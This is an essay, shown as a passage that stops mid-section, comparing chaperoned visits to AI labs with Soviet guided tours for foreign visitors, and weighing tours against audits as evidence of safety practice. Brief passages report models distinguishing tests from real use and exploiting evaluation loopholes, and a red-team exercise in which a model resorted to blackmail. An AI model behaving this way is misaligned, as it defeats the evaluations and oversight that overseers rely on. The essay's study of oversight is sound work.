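# Guided visits to AI labs as evidence of safety practice, and the Soviet precedent

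## What is a controlled tour, and what is it asked to prove?

In *What Is Claude?* (*New Yorker*, February 2026), Lewis-Kraus describes a first visit, in May 2025, to the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Outsiders could enter only two of the company's ten floors. Even in the tenth-floor café, which was technically outside the secure area, a chaperone accompanied Lewis-Kraus to the bathroom. How much can such a restricted visit show about whether Claude is safe?

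Such guests at AI companies include journalists, officials, scholars, clergy and celebrities. Few people will read a technical evaluation of an AI model, and many more will read a magazine profile or hear a visitor talk about the people who build it, so these accounts shape what the public believes about safety. A favourable account may be accurate, but the company that arranges the visit has a large stake in how it turns out. Anthropic's latest valuation was $350 billion when Lewis-Kraus wrote, and by late November 2026 *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a public company worth $1 trillion.

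### The four controls

A controlled tour is a visit in which the host controls who comes, what they see, whom they talk to, or what they may publish. The host is the company or state that arranges the visit and gains from a favorable account of it.

A company begins to control a tour when it chooses the guests. If it invites ten people and turns down ten others, the public reads only what the ten guests wrote. The choice also determines what expertise the guests have. A novelist or a bishop may be good at judging whether a researcher is sincere but poor at judging whether the researcher has designed a sound test.

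The route determines which facts a guest can observe and which the guest only hears about. Lewis-Kraus writes that employees had bought small cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal, from an experimental office shop that Claude ran. Somebody told him that the cubes sat on almost all the desks on the closed floors, but he could not go and look. The claim about the cubes is unimportant, but a similar assurance about how the people on those floors deal with a failed safety test would matter a good deal.

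Hosts can choose the people a guest meets, and they can also sit in on the conversations. On an early visit, Lewis-Kraus met an Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger, who was wearing a T-shirt with the logo of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that the company's leadership was keeping its distance from. The writer's "minder" from the press office quickly messaged a colleague in dismay. Staff who know that a press officer is listening have a reason to watch their words, and some would do so even if no press officer were there. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, expect employees to censor themselves even with independent reviewers, because they fear retaliation, want to protect their pay, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement.

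The terms of publication are the hardest control for a reader to detect, because the finished account seldom shows where something is missing. A host may ask for the right to approve quotations, or for a nondisclosure agreement, which forbids the visitor to reveal what they saw or heard. Similar contracts bind people who know far more than any guest. Vendrov (2026) explains in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, an account of a junior job there in 2022 and 2023, that the chosen memories lean towards emotionally intense moments partly because sharing them does not violate the spirit of the confidentiality agreements.

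A host can control a tour without bad intent. Anthropic has secrets worth stealing, and Lewis-Kraus mentions people who skulk outside the office with telephoto lenses. But a visitor usually cannot tell whether a company has closed a floor to protect trade secrets or to hide a mess. Control also comes in degrees, and a host can control the route closely while having little say over the text. The *New Yorker* article includes many details that no press office would have picked, such as the Claude-run shop's cash-flow problems and its imaginary payment account.

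A showcase site is a real institution, better than the typical one, that the host keeps ready for visitors. Deceptive tours are often called "Potemkin villages", after the sham settlements that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up along the Dnieper for Catherine the Great in 1787, but that story is largely legend, and later tours, including those run by Soviet visitor agencies, usually showed real places. A visitor to a showcase site can report truthfully on everything in view and still be badly wrong about the country, because the mistake lies in assuming that other schools or factories are like the one on the tour. Examining the site more closely does not correct this mistake. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, uses the term "abstraction error" for the same mistake in its own field, where someone examines one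 part in isolation and treats it as sufficient to judge the whole.

### Labs, deployed systems and safety practice

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI. Brundage and colleagues count models and systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the state of the art. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, instead covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are well-known examples. The word "lab" is a little misleading, since these are businesses with products and customers.

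Lewis-Kraus calls a model "a monumental pile of small numbers". It converts words into numbers and the results back into words. People use a system, which is the model together with its instructions, filters, tools and settings. A deployed system is one that people are using, inside or outside the company.

Internal use of AI models is easy to forget. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, though it separately requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use. Brundage and colleagues count internal use as deployment, which is more useful for judging safety because, as they point out, a company might keep certain dangerous systems in-house or give only selected customers a version with fewer guardrails. The concern has some basis in experience, as the website of Anthropic's Alignment team lists an October 2026 report on unintended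 actions that Claude took during evaluations and internal use.

Companies also keep adjusting deployed models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding that was accurate when made may mislead within days or weeks. *What Is Claude?* was published nine months after the first visit it describes.

Safety practice means what a company routinely does to test, monitor, restrict and correct its systems, rather than what it says it does. Before release, staff test whether a new model could, for instance, help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team is one group that stress-tests models in this way. If the results are worrying, the company adds safeguards, which are technical measures or procedures meant to prevent harm, such as a filter that blocks certain requests. After release, it has to monitor the system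 for misuse and unexpected behaviour, and it needs a way to respond when something goes wrong. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Someone must also have the power to stop a release. Anthropic used that power in November 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Outsiders learned of the pause from a published essay, without visiting the lab.

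### Four claims that a visit might support

A favourable account of a lab visit could count as evidence for any of these claims:

1. The staff care about safety.
2. Safety teams and procedures exist.
3. People follow the procedures.
4. The deployed systems are safe.

They get harder to establish as the list goes on, and a visitor's evidence gets thinner.

Conversation is reasonable evidence that staff care about safety. The journalist Kevin Roose, in a passage quoted on a blog by Willison (2023), found dread to be "a dominant theme" of conversations at Anthropic, and felt like a restaurant critic whose kitchen staff would talk only about food poisoning. The worry is probably sincere, since people can rehearse a message but sustained worry across many conversations is hard to fake, and the company recruits people who have it. But a visitor can't tell from these conversations whether the organisation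 has acted on the worry, and a frightened researcher may have no say over release dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the company's safety culture relatively strong but inadequate, which is coherent because staff can care about safety without the company being safe.

A visit can confirm that safety teams and procedures exist, but this information is usually public already. Anthropic describes its safety teams on its website. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. SB 53 now requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

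Whether people follow the procedures depends on events spread over months. Homewood and colleagues observe that it is often unclear, even to senior management, board members and employees with limited visibility, whether AI companies adhere to their own frameworks. In their mock example of a review, a company has promised that its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe, will stay accurate after release. The reviewer breaks this promise into items with yes-or-no answers: two named people monitor the safety case, a review of possible threats takes place every quarter, and a meeting follows each release. A visitor could easily meet both monitors, but would need the records to know whether last quarter's review happened.

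Some promises are so loose that a reviewer could find perfect compliance and learn very little. A company that says it "may" consult outside experts, for example, keeps that commitment even if it consults nobody.

Even if the procedures are clear and everyone follows them, the deployed systems may be unsafe, because the procedures may not be good enough. Homewood and colleagues separate a compliance review, which checks whether a company does what its framework says, from an adequacy review, which checks whether doing so would keep the risks acceptable. There is now a particular reason to doubt that the procedures are adequate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A team might run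 every test on its list, record every result honestly, and still release a system that behaves differently once customers have it.

A good record so far doesn't prove good practice either, because a careless company's model can be harmless simply because it is weak. Staff attitudes do have some bearing on the later claims. Staff who did not care would probably skip the tedious parts of a procedure, so a visitor who found widespread indifference would have learned something important. Finding concern settles much less, because nearly all the later claims on the list can be false even when staff care.

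### Tours, interviews, demonstrations, inspections and audits

These activities overlap in practice. A tour usually includes interviews and perhaps a demonstration, and an auditor may use both. The activities differ mainly in who chooses the evidence and whether anyone can check it against other evidence.

In an interview the visitor chooses the questions, and a persistent interviewer can get well beyond the host's plan. The answers are still testimony, limited by what the person knows and is willing to say. Even an honest employee of a large lab may know little outside their own part of it. Vendrov describes today's Anthropic as an organisation "with many silos and secrets" and admits to having very little idea of what happens there overall.

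A demonstration shows what a system did under conditions that the demonstrator set up. It can be candid, as the failing office shop was, and it can also be meant to persuade, though not necessarily that the system is safe. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told Lewis-Kraus, in a remark that Willison (2026) quotes, that the point of an exercise in which a model resorted to blackmail was to have "something to describe to policymakers", with results vivid enough to make the risk real to people who had never considered it. A host may therefore choose to show dangers in its own kind of product, and a reader who discounts only the reassuring parts of a visit will overlook that choice.

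An inspection gives an outsider the authority to examine a site, its equipment or its records, and to choose at least some of what to look at. In an audit, someone the audited party does not control checks stated claims or standards against records, systems and people. The staff walkthrough, one of the sources of evidence that Homewood and colleagues list for reviewers, looks much like a tour, because the reviewer walks through the workplace and watches people at their jobs. But the reviewer traces one workflow from start to finish, writes down each step and who is responsible for it, and can then compare the result with internal reports, system logs and direct tests of the model. A guest on a tour sees part of the workflow and is told about the rest.

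Calling an assessment an audit does not guarantee any of this. Brundage and colleagues note that AI developers usually give outside assessors access to non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They also want rules to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. An assessment on such terms gives the developer control over who comes, what they see and what they may publish, so it still resembles a controlled tour in many ways, even though the assessor has more access than a visiting journalist.

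## How did Soviet authorities manage their foreign visitors?

Historians can now read much of the paperwork behind the tours that the Soviet authorities ran in the 1920s and 1930s, which readers of a visitor's account hardly ever see. The agencies in charge kept itineraries, bills and confidential reports on their guests, and the archives opened after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. *Western Intellectuals and the Soviet Union, 1920–40* (Stern, 2007) relies mainly on unpublished files of this kind. *Le voyage de Monsieur Herriot* (Dmytrychyn, 2018) cites the historian Michael David-Fox's estimate that nearly 100,000 foreigners came in those two decades. The hosts took the most trouble over people who were influential at home, including many "fellow travellers", sympathisers who did not belong to a Communist party.

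### VOKS and Intourist

VOKS, the All-Union Society for Cultural Relations with Foreign Countries, dates from 1925. The Communist Party's Central Committee had helped to create it, and its leaders answered to the party's department of culture and propaganda, although the word "society" suggested independence. Its representatives abroad were usually Soviet diplomats who did this work in addition to their main jobs. Other bodies looked after foreign Communists, while VOKS sought out writers, scientists, doctors and teachers who might never have read party literature. Under its regulations, staff had to find people and organisations "capable of serving as conduits of our cultural influence".

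VOKS also helped set up friendship societies abroad and tried to keep its role in them quiet. In 1927 its first head, Olga Kameneva, proposed a talk on Soviet music for a new French society, to be held "away from the embassy, of course". French listeners would presumably trust a French committee more than a Soviet ambassador.

Intourist, founded in 1929, was the state travel agency. Lomíček (2014) writes that VOKS concentrated on the social elite, while Intourist tried to make Soviet travel a mass business. One of Intourist's English-language brochures promised a guide and a car at the station, three good meals a day, and complete freedom: "You go where you want to go". The agency had to earn foreign currency as well as win admiration, and Orlov and Popov (2021) point out in *Show All the Advantages of Socialism* that these aims conflicted. Paying tourists often wanted old churches and a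 holiday without politics. According to Dmytrychyn, Intourist even offered hunting parties.

### From the invitation to the newspaper article

Visits began with a choice of whom to invite. Around 1927 or 1928 someone, apparently a French friend of VOKS, listed writers and artists who might cooperate or move "to the left". Several, including Louis Aragon and André Gide, took up the Soviet cause a few years later, though Gide turned against it after his visit in 1936.

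Later, guests recruited one another. The novelist André Malraux sent VOKS the writer Pierre Drieu La Rochelle, who was then wavering between Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Malraux also advised the VOKS chairman, Aleksandr Arosev, on what to show him. An invitation could also be a reward. When a VOKS official asked the party for permission to invite the Danish writer Martin Andersen Nexø, he listed Nexø's past services to the Soviet cause and added that a boycott of his books had left him short of money.

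By the 1930s most guests arrived with requests of their own, such as the new Moscow metro, a maternity clinic, a school or a particular film. This way of recruiting had shaped those requests, probably without the guests noticing. Earlier visitors had told later ones what was worth seeing, so guests could choose every stop and still ask only for what VOKS had already prepared. Stern found no requests in the guides' reports for anything off the "set menu".

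Staff also tried to judge each guest's attitude to the Soviet Union. In October 1929 Georges Lefebvre, a reporter on the French newspaper *Le Journal*, came to study living conditions. Tsetsilia Rabinovich, the head of the section for France and its neighbours, warned her Leningrad colleagues that they could judge him by the newspaper he worked for, and that he knew Russian well but tried to hide it. She said they should be reserved with him, "although on the surface remain very polite".

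Soviet authorities also used what the sociologist Paul Hollander later named the "techniques of hospitality", all the measures hosts use to influence what a guest perceives and concludes. Visitors' comfort depended on their rank. In 1927 the Communist novelist Henri Barbusse got a suite at the Metropol hotel, a secretary and a long run of banquets, while two less committed French writers shared a room in a hostel for scholars. VOKS later offered the composer Maurice Ravel free travel and ten concerts at 1,000 roubles each, though he never came. Visiting writers could collect fees for their articles in Soviet newspapers, but they could not spend the money abroad, so they used it for more touring.

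Flattery worked best when it came from people whose judgement the guest respected. Before the French painter Albert Marquet arrived in 1934, the Moscow office asked colleagues in Leningrad to arrange a suitable welcome at the station, and to find out first whether it was worth "making a lot of noise". It chose artists and critics to keep him company at all times. The paintings in the Russian Museum did not impress him, and his interpreter admitted that his highest praise was "not bad". He enjoyed the company of Leningrad's artists far more.

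In the 1920s, guests could still leave the official programme. The American novelist Theodore Dreiser and the German critic Walter Benjamin both walked around Moscow without an official. In the 1930s, VOKS stopped tolerating such departures. An earlier list of visits for a British doctor included a collective farm, a law court, a maternity hospital, a venereal disease clinic and Lefortovo prison. Stories about Soviet prisons were circulating in the West, and letting foreigners walk through a decent one was a good way to counter them.

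Even then, the staff did not always know what they would find at a site. At Mnevniki, a village near Moscow, a guide led her group into a dried-out farm full of flies, where dirty children were sleeping on camp beds. The farm's agronomist was as shocked as the guide and agreed that nobody should show such a place to foreigners.

Soviet hosts managed visitors mainly through guide-interpreters, since few guests spoke Russian. Arosev called the guides "barrage units leading the army". They translated, kept to the timetable, and explained away whatever they could not keep guests from seeing. One guide, Ludmila Rastigher-Ronskaya, spent seven weeks in Central Asia in 1929 with the French journalist Andrée Viollis, travelling on packed trains and staying in bad hotels. Ronskaya argued that one could not expect London comforts in Bukhara, which had had no drinking water a year earlier. Viollis understood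 this but still disliked the hotels. Ronskaya wrote to Moscow that she was exhausted, and evidently expected her superiors to blame her for any hostile article.

The guides also tried to control whom a guest met. When the German novelist Lion Feuchtwanger visited in the winter of 1936–37, his guide and a senior official tried to screen his callers, according to Stern's article about the interpreters, *Moscow 1937* (2007). Some got through, including an actress who told him that she had slept in a park for two weeks because she had nowhere to live. He was so agitated that he could hardly wait to tell his guide. The approved Soviet writers were franker than one might expect, but speaking freely was dangerous. When one of them told Feuchtwanger that Russia had never had its own school of painting, a note on the guide's report recorded who had said it.

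From 1936 the reports followed a standard form, with spaces for the visitor's statements, the interpreter's conclusions and an assessment of the visitor's character. Stern concluded that the staff were using them to grade the guests, though she had first assumed that VOKS used them to improve the programme. Lady Abdy, who was Russian by birth and English by marriage, made no complaints, but she chatted in Russian with factory workers and remarked that the Soviet leaders were uneducated. Somebody pencilled "What impudence!" on the report and ordered VOKS to stop looking after her. Historians have to read these reports warily, because an anxious guide had reason to exaggerate a guest's enthusiasm or, during the purges, a guest's hostility.

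Before a guest left, the guide tried to find out what the guest would say at home. VOKS filed letters of thanks, collected reviews of visitors' books, and sent former guests material for lectures and articles. In *In Place of Profit* (1933), the American Harry F. Ward thanks VOKS for arranging contacts and living conditions, and for permission to reprint material from its journal. Readers who took the book for an outsider's report were therefore reading some text that VOKS had published.

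Praise from foreigners was also useful inside the country. Dmytrychyn notes that when Stalin reported on the first five-year plan in January 1933, he quoted a letter from a foreign workers' delegation praising Soviet successes. Few Soviet citizens could check what foreigners really thought, although they could see what was in the shops.

### Bolshevo

The secret police ran one showcase site, a labour commune for young offenders and homeless children in the village of Bolshevo, near Moscow. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, which announces a talk by David-Fox, calls it perhaps the most famous of the model institutions on the tour.

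Bolshevo was a real commune. Hillig, in *Die Arbeitskommune der OGPU in Bolševo*, describes a libertarian style of teaching there, and Bugaeva traces the methods of the police communes to pre-revolutionary Russian experiments and to the American philosopher John Dewey. The police, then called the OGPU, were proud enough of such work to commission a feature film about it, *The Road to Life* (1931). In a later article, Bugaeva (2022) describes the communes as a kind of "island of freedom", even though one of the harshest organisations in the Soviet state created them.

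That quality made Bolshevo so effective. An admiring visitor, whose book *Russian Justice* describes the commune in 1934, found its atmosphere hard to convey and thought people could only go and see for themselves. The visitor also thought such places would do much to make up for the OGPU's "darker deeds". A visit could settle whether Bolshevo was humane, but the OGPU was also running the forced-labour camps.

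Visitors were not meant to see some parts of the commune. In 1936 a guide took Gabrielle Duchêne, the secretary general of the French friendship society, to Bolshevo and led her by mistake into its worst dormitory. The guide hurriedly explained that the residents had only just arrived. Then a young inmate introduced himself as the stepson of the sculptor Jacques Lipchitz. The stepson had vanished some years before while visiting the Soviet Union. He said he had been locked up in Bolshevo for six years, and he gave Duchêne a message for his mother in France. The guide wrote, "We should guard ourselves from such meetings," and the matter went to VOKS's Secret Department, which Stern identifies as a branch of the secret police.

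Lipchitz toured the country in 1935. He thanked his hosts, promised talks and articles about Soviet art, and received a commission for a bust of the founder of the secret police. Stern does not accuse him of insincerity, but she wonders whether he was trying to stay on good terms with the people who held his stepson. The stepson did not get out of the Soviet camps until 1957. Nobody who heard Lipchitz praise Soviet art in Paris could have known about this pressure.

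### Shaw in 1931

George Bernard Shaw visited the Soviet Union in July 1931 with a group that included Lord and Lady Astor. The state publishers' association had invited him, and VOKS looked after him. The programme included Leningrad and Moscow, and Stalin received the group.

On 26 July the hosts celebrated Shaw's seventy-fifth birthday in the Column Hall of the House of the Unions in Moscow. Speakers read out his tributes to the Soviet Union, including one from the day before in Leningrad, where he had said that he would leave the world with sadness if it did not follow Lenin. Anatoly Lunacharsky, the former commissar for education, hoped that Shaw would support this "by word and deed" once he was home, and a workers' representative hoped that he would go on speaking in the same way in England. The speakers phrased these hopes as compliments, but they fairly clearly expected Shaw to praise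 the Soviet Union at home in return for the hospitality.

In his reply to the speeches, Shaw said that he had already been telling the truth about the Soviet Union for ten years, and that he had not come to learn something he could tell the English. He had come because people objected that he had never been there. "Now I can go back and say I have seen it," he said. By his own account, the trip gave other people a reason to believe him without giving him any new reason for his own beliefs.

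The programme left out the countryside under forced collectivisation. By Dmytrychyn's figure, the authorities deported close to two million people from there, whole families at a time. The worst of the famine came after Shaw had gone home. In March 1933, when it was near its height, he and twenty others signed a letter to the *Manchester Guardian* as recent visitors, saying that they had nowhere seen the sort of privation that people in the West endured. Shaw had spent less than two weeks in the country, more than eighteen months earlier, so he was using what he had seen in 1931 to answer reports about 1933.

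### The Webbs in 1932

Sidney and Beatrice Webb were harder to dismiss because they knew how to examine an institution. They had helped to found the London School of Economics and had spent forty years studying trade unions, cooperatives and local government. But they were both over seventy when they arrived in the Soviet Union in May 1932, neither spoke Russian, and they stayed for about two months. Beatrice had also admitted in her diary that January that it was useless to deny their prejudice in the country's favour.

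The Webbs' hosts included the central union of consumer cooperatives, which suited guests who had written about cooperatives for most of their lives. The Webbs saw farms and factories and questioned officials at length. They did not get a clear view of the food crisis, although according to Dmytrychyn the French diplomatic service already had warnings about famine that spring.

VOKS kept track of what came of the Webbs' visit. According to Stern's summary of its notes, the Webbs went home enthusiastic and planned magazine articles, a BBC talk and a book. Beatrice agreed to become vice-chair of the British friendship society. The couple were especially grateful to VOKS and the cooperative union, and asked both to send more material quickly.

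The book, *Soviet Communism: A New Civilisation?*, came out in 1935 in two volumes totalling more than a thousand pages. It describes the system of councils, party, unions and cooperatives in great detail, largely as official documents presented it. The Webbs asked whether there had been a famine and mostly answered no, putting much of the blame for shortages on peasants who had refused to sow or harvest. They removed the question mark from the title for the second edition in 1937, during the Great Terror.

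A book like this was better founded than Shaw's after-dinner remarks in one respect, since they had done an enormous amount of reading. But most of that reading came from the same host as the tour, so it could not serve as a check on what they had seen. A thorough account of how elections and farms were supposed to work told readers little about how they actually worked.

### Herriot in 1933

Édouard Herriot, the mayor of Lyon, was a leader of the French centre-left and had been prime minister three times. By the summer of 1933 several Western reporters, among them Gareth Jones and Malcolm Muggeridge, had described mass hunger in Ukraine and the North Caucasus, part of a famine that killed millions. Herriot accepted a Soviet invitation that August and said his "sole object" was to study conditions, according to *M. Herriot* (1933) in the *Otago Daily Times*.

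In a memo that reached Nikolai Krestinsky, a senior official in the foreign commissariat, on 15 August, the host reasoned that Herriot should see a farm in Ukraine because the "false information" about famine mainly concerned that region. If he saw one elsewhere, he might make "incorrect" statements. In Dmytrychyn's account of the memo, the essential thing was to choose the right collective farm and to organise his conversation with the peasants skilfully. The usual route for such guests included no collective farm, so the hosts changed it. Besides showing the country at its best, they were now choosing the place and the people to refute a specific and true accusation, that there was famine in Ukraine.

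Soviet authorities also prepared the cities. A couple named Lang watched the clean-up of Kyiv on the eve of Herriot's arrival, and Father Ihor Hubarzhevskyi describes the city's sudden transformation in his *Reminiscences about the Holodomor in Kyiv* (1963). The Russian Archives catalogue entry for *Herriot in Kiev* (1933) records that a Soviet crew filmed Herriot speaking into a microphone at Kyiv station on 27 August.

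Herriot reported what his hosts had hoped for. He said that Ukraine was "like a garden in full bloom" (MDWiki, *Édouard Herriot*). He called it ridiculous to suggest that anybody had hidden anything from him or shown him only the best (*Ashburton Guardian*, *Russia's Destiny*, 1933). His book *L'Orient* followed within months. Ewald Ammende, who was trying to organise relief for the starving, wrote that Herriot's denials had made the greatest of impressions all over Europe. Vasily Grossman later used the episode in his novel *Everything Flows*, in which starving villagers find a scrap of newspaper about a French minister's visit to a kindergarten. The children had told him about their lunch of chicken broth and rice croquettes.

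Dmytrychyn doubts that the tour deceived Herriot, and her evidence is fairly strong. French diplomats had been sending warnings since the spring of 1932, and Herriot was foreign minister for part of that year. The French embassy in Moscow used the word "famine" in May 1933. But Hitler had come to power that January, and Herriot wanted France and the Soviet Union on the same side. *Conditions in Russia* (*Otago Daily Times*, 1933) quotes a speech he gave after his return, in which he said that, since the Soviets sought closer relations, "my duty, novel as it may appear, is to rejoice". Dmytrychyn calls this wilful blindness in the service of what he took to be higher aims. If she is right, the tour mattered mainly because of what it allowed him to say, and less because of any effect on his beliefs.

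### Why did it work?

In *Political Pilgrims* (1981), Hollander argued that many Western intellectuals were estranged from their own societies, especially during the Depression, and went looking for a country with the moral purpose that theirs seemed to have lost. The hosts then encouraged the sympathy that visitors brought with them. Hollander thought the personal treatment of guests might well matter more than the careful selection of sights.

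Some of the archival evidence supports him. Marquet was charmed by the painters, though the paintings bored him. Feuchtwanger is a more complicated case. He complained about the lights, the furniture and the post, and worried about thieves in his hotel room, yet he went home and wrote a book that praised Stalin's Soviet Union and justified the show trials. He had also received an ovation in a theatre and met Stalin privately. Perhaps guests tolerate poor accommodation when their hosts make them feel important.

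Critics attacked both Hollander's method and his motives. Kirkus Reviews objected that intellectuals who had kept their critical sense got "little or no attention" in the book, and saw it as a concealed attack from the right that relied on guilt by association. The objection to the sample is serious because a scholar who studies only the visitors who were taken in can't tell whether estrangement and banquets explain why they were. The sceptics may have been just as estranged and received the same hospitality.

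Ed Crane, president of the libertarian Cato Institute, thought Hollander's collected quotations were devastating. They include Shaw's remark that the Soviet Union "humanely and judiciously liquidates a handful of exploiters and speculators". But in *The Pilgrim's Paradigm*, published in Reason, Crane dismissed much of Hollander's explanation as pop psychology and blamed its failure on Hollander's neoconservative politics. Hollander had grown up in Communist Budapest and had reasons to dislike admirers of the system. So does Stern, whose grandfather spent eighteen months in a Moscow jail during the Terror. Their backgrounds are a reason to check their quotations, but only a weak argument against their conclusions.

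David-Fox's *Showcasing the Great Experiment* (2011) draws on the hosts' papers. Earlier scholars, Times Higher Education observes, had almost always explained visitors' attraction to the Soviet Union from what the visitors wrote. David-Fox found that the visits influenced the hosts as well as the guests. Officials learned about the West from their guests, and years of building model institutions and teaching foreigners to see the future in them helped to shape Stalinism at home. He argues that the hosts partly believed in what they showed, because they saw the model school or commune as an early example of what the whole country would become.

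An escort's reports from 1920 make this easier to believe. Aleksandr Lozovskii, a trade union official, took foreign labour delegates down the Volga by steamboat and then reported that he had "no qualms" about having shown them Soviet Russia just as it was. Albert publishes the reports in translation in *I have no qualms about ... having shown Soviet Russia*. Lozovskii may have been protecting himself, but he was writing to colleagues, so the reports were not an attempt to deceive foreigners.

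The hosts were also poor judges of their guests. Ronskaya was sure that Viollis was at heart an opponent, but years later Viollis spoke eagerly of wanting to see Moscow again. Arosev warned Stalin that Feuchtwanger might turn out like Gide, shortly before Feuchtwanger wrote the sort of book the party wanted. VOKS was also inefficient, and one friendly artist reported a saying in France that it never answered letters. Stern, who has read many of the same kinds of files as David-Fox, puts more weight on manipulation and can point to secret instructions and hidden subsidies. Laamanen (2016), in *VOKS, Cultural Diplomacy and the Shadow of the Lubianka*, describes an agency that both made propaganda and promoted real dialogue until the purges almost destroyed it. Shabasova, in *Western Intellectuals in the Soviet Union in the Late 1920s*, departs furthest from Stern's view, concluding that the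 guests' favourable views came from their search for answers to problems at home and not from successful diplomacy.

Shaw, the Webbs and Herriot fit Shabasova's view better than the idea of a brilliant deception, since all four had strong reasons to approve of the Soviet Union before they left home. Marquet is the best candidate for a real conversion. Stern presents him as a politically neutral guest whom the programme turned into an ardent sympathiser, but the main source for his change of heart is a report by VOKS, whose interpreter had an incentive to report a success. Because VOKS picked so many guests for their sympathies, the number who later praised the country is weak evidence of how persuasive the tours were.

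## Why did some visitors see past the tour?

Shaw, the Webbs and Herriot all went home with the account their hosts wanted. Other visitors, some just as sympathetic and just as well looked after, came back with a much more accurate one.

### Jones and Duranty in 1933

On 10 March 1933 the Welsh journalist Gareth Jones got off his train from Moscow about seventy kilometres short of Kharkiv, where the Soviet Press Department had arranged for him to see a new tractor factory. He spent the next three days walking through more than twenty villages and collective farms, sharing his food with starving peasants and writing down what they told him (Otten, *Gareth Jones*, 2019).

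Jones spoke fluent Russian, so he needed no guide. The Yorkshire Post's *Famine in Russia* (1933) called him the first foreigner to visit the countryside since the authorities had forbidden correspondents to leave Moscow. He also kept quiet until he had left the country, then spoke to the press in Berlin on 29 March. The New York Evening Post ran his statement as *Famine Grips Russia Millions Dying, Idle on Rise, Says Briton* (1933). History Matters' *Mr. Jones* notes that the Manchester Guardian had already published Malcolm Muggeridge's reports on the famine over the previous few days.

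Walter Duranty, the Moscow correspondent of the New York Times and a Pulitzer prizewinner, replied on 31 March in *Russians Hungry, But Not Starving* (Duranty, 1933), calling Jones's account "a big scare story". Jones had told him about a forty-mile walk near Kharkiv, which Duranty thought "a rather inadequate cross-section of a big country". Duranty had made his own inquiries at Soviet commissariats and foreign embassies, and among British specialists working in the country. He concluded that food was short and many people were dying of diseases due to malnutrition, "but there is no famine".

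Duranty was right that forty miles of one region was too small a sample to show how a whole country was eating. But officials had not prepared those villages for a visitor, whereas the commissariats had every reason to mislead Duranty. He also wrote that he believed Jones about the lack of bread, because he knew the same to be true of other parts of Ukraine, the North Caucasus, the lower Volga and Kazakhstan. They mostly disagreed about what to call it, and Duranty chose the wrong word for an event that killed at least five million people, by the cautious estimate Otten gives. His version still prevailed in the West for years.

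### Gide in 1936

The French novelist André Gide had been declaring his love for the Soviet Union for three years when he went there in the summer of 1936 as a guest of the Union of Soviet Writers. His hosts gave him a private railway carriage and many banquets, and he spoke in Red Square at Maxim Gorky's funeral. Afterwards he published a book criticizing the country. It sold more than 100,000 copies in France within a few weeks, according to Time's *Books* column, which attributed the sales partly to his having gone as an avowed Communist.

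In *Return from the U.S.S.R.* (1937), Gide describes travelling with the official interpreter and five companions he had chosen himself. One of them, the Dutch writer Jef Last, spoke Russian and was on his fourth visit, so Gide had a translator who did not work for his hosts and who could compare what they saw with earlier years. The comparison sometimes favoured the hosts. When the others complained about the food, Last marvelled at how much better it had become in two years.

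Gide left the programme in small ways. He watched two or three hundred people queue outside a Moscow shop before it opened, asked why they came so early, and went in later to look at the goods, which he found hideous. Near Sukhum he stayed in a superb hotel with its own model farm, where every hen had a numbered ring on its leg. Across the stream he found a row of hovels where four people shared a room eight feet by six. He had picked up the habit in the Congo, where he left the governor's car to talk to people, and he wrote that the colonies had taught him to distrust any "information" he could not verify.

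Some of his unplanned stops raised his opinion of the country. He came across village schools and clubs that no one had thought to show him, and he admired them mainly because nobody had prepared them for a visitor. If what visitors find off the planned route is real evidence, it should sometimes be favorable.

Gide also learned a good deal on the route, because his hosts could hardly prepare their staff for every unexpected request the way they could prepare a farm. At a banquet near Sukhum, Last proposed a toast to the Republican side in the Spanish civil war. The guests applauded awkwardly and then drank to Stalin, because *Pravda* had not yet announced a position on Spain. At the post office in Gori, Stalin's birthplace, Gide tried to send him a telegram of thanks. The translator refused to address Stalin as "you" and insisted on adding a title such as "leader of the workers".

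André Gide had heard the case against the Soviet Union before he went there. Von Vegesack (1986), in *Den stalinistiska kampanjen mot franske författaren André Gide*, describes an open letter to Gide in which the revolutionary writer Victor Serge set out the regime's abuses. Kharitonova (2016), in *К истории публикации "Возвращения из СССР" Андре Жида*, finds that Gide had drawn close to anti-Stalinists after a writers' congress in Paris in 1935, and that officials in Moscow had a false picture of him. The officials also seem to have misjudged what would please him. In *Second Thoughts on the U.S.S.R.* (1938), he called himself "a rather bad investment" and complained that they had tried to seduce him with the privileges he hated at home.

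Critics on the left called Gide's survey superficial, much as Duranty had described Jones's. Gide replied that the country was most attractive at first sight, so a superficial visitor would have admired it. That is a good answer for his first book, but his later criticism owed less to the trip because, as The Spectator (1937) noted, he had by then been reading Trotsky, Serge and other critics of the regime.

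### Gliksman and Bolshevo

Gide also visited Bolshevo and was nearly as impressed as everyone else. He credited the settlement to Gorky, did not mention the secret police, and wrote that the former criminals lived "under no leadership but their own". Their speeches about their conversion reminded him of a revivalist meeting he had attended in Switzerland, but he still ranked Bolshevo among the state's most remarkable successes.

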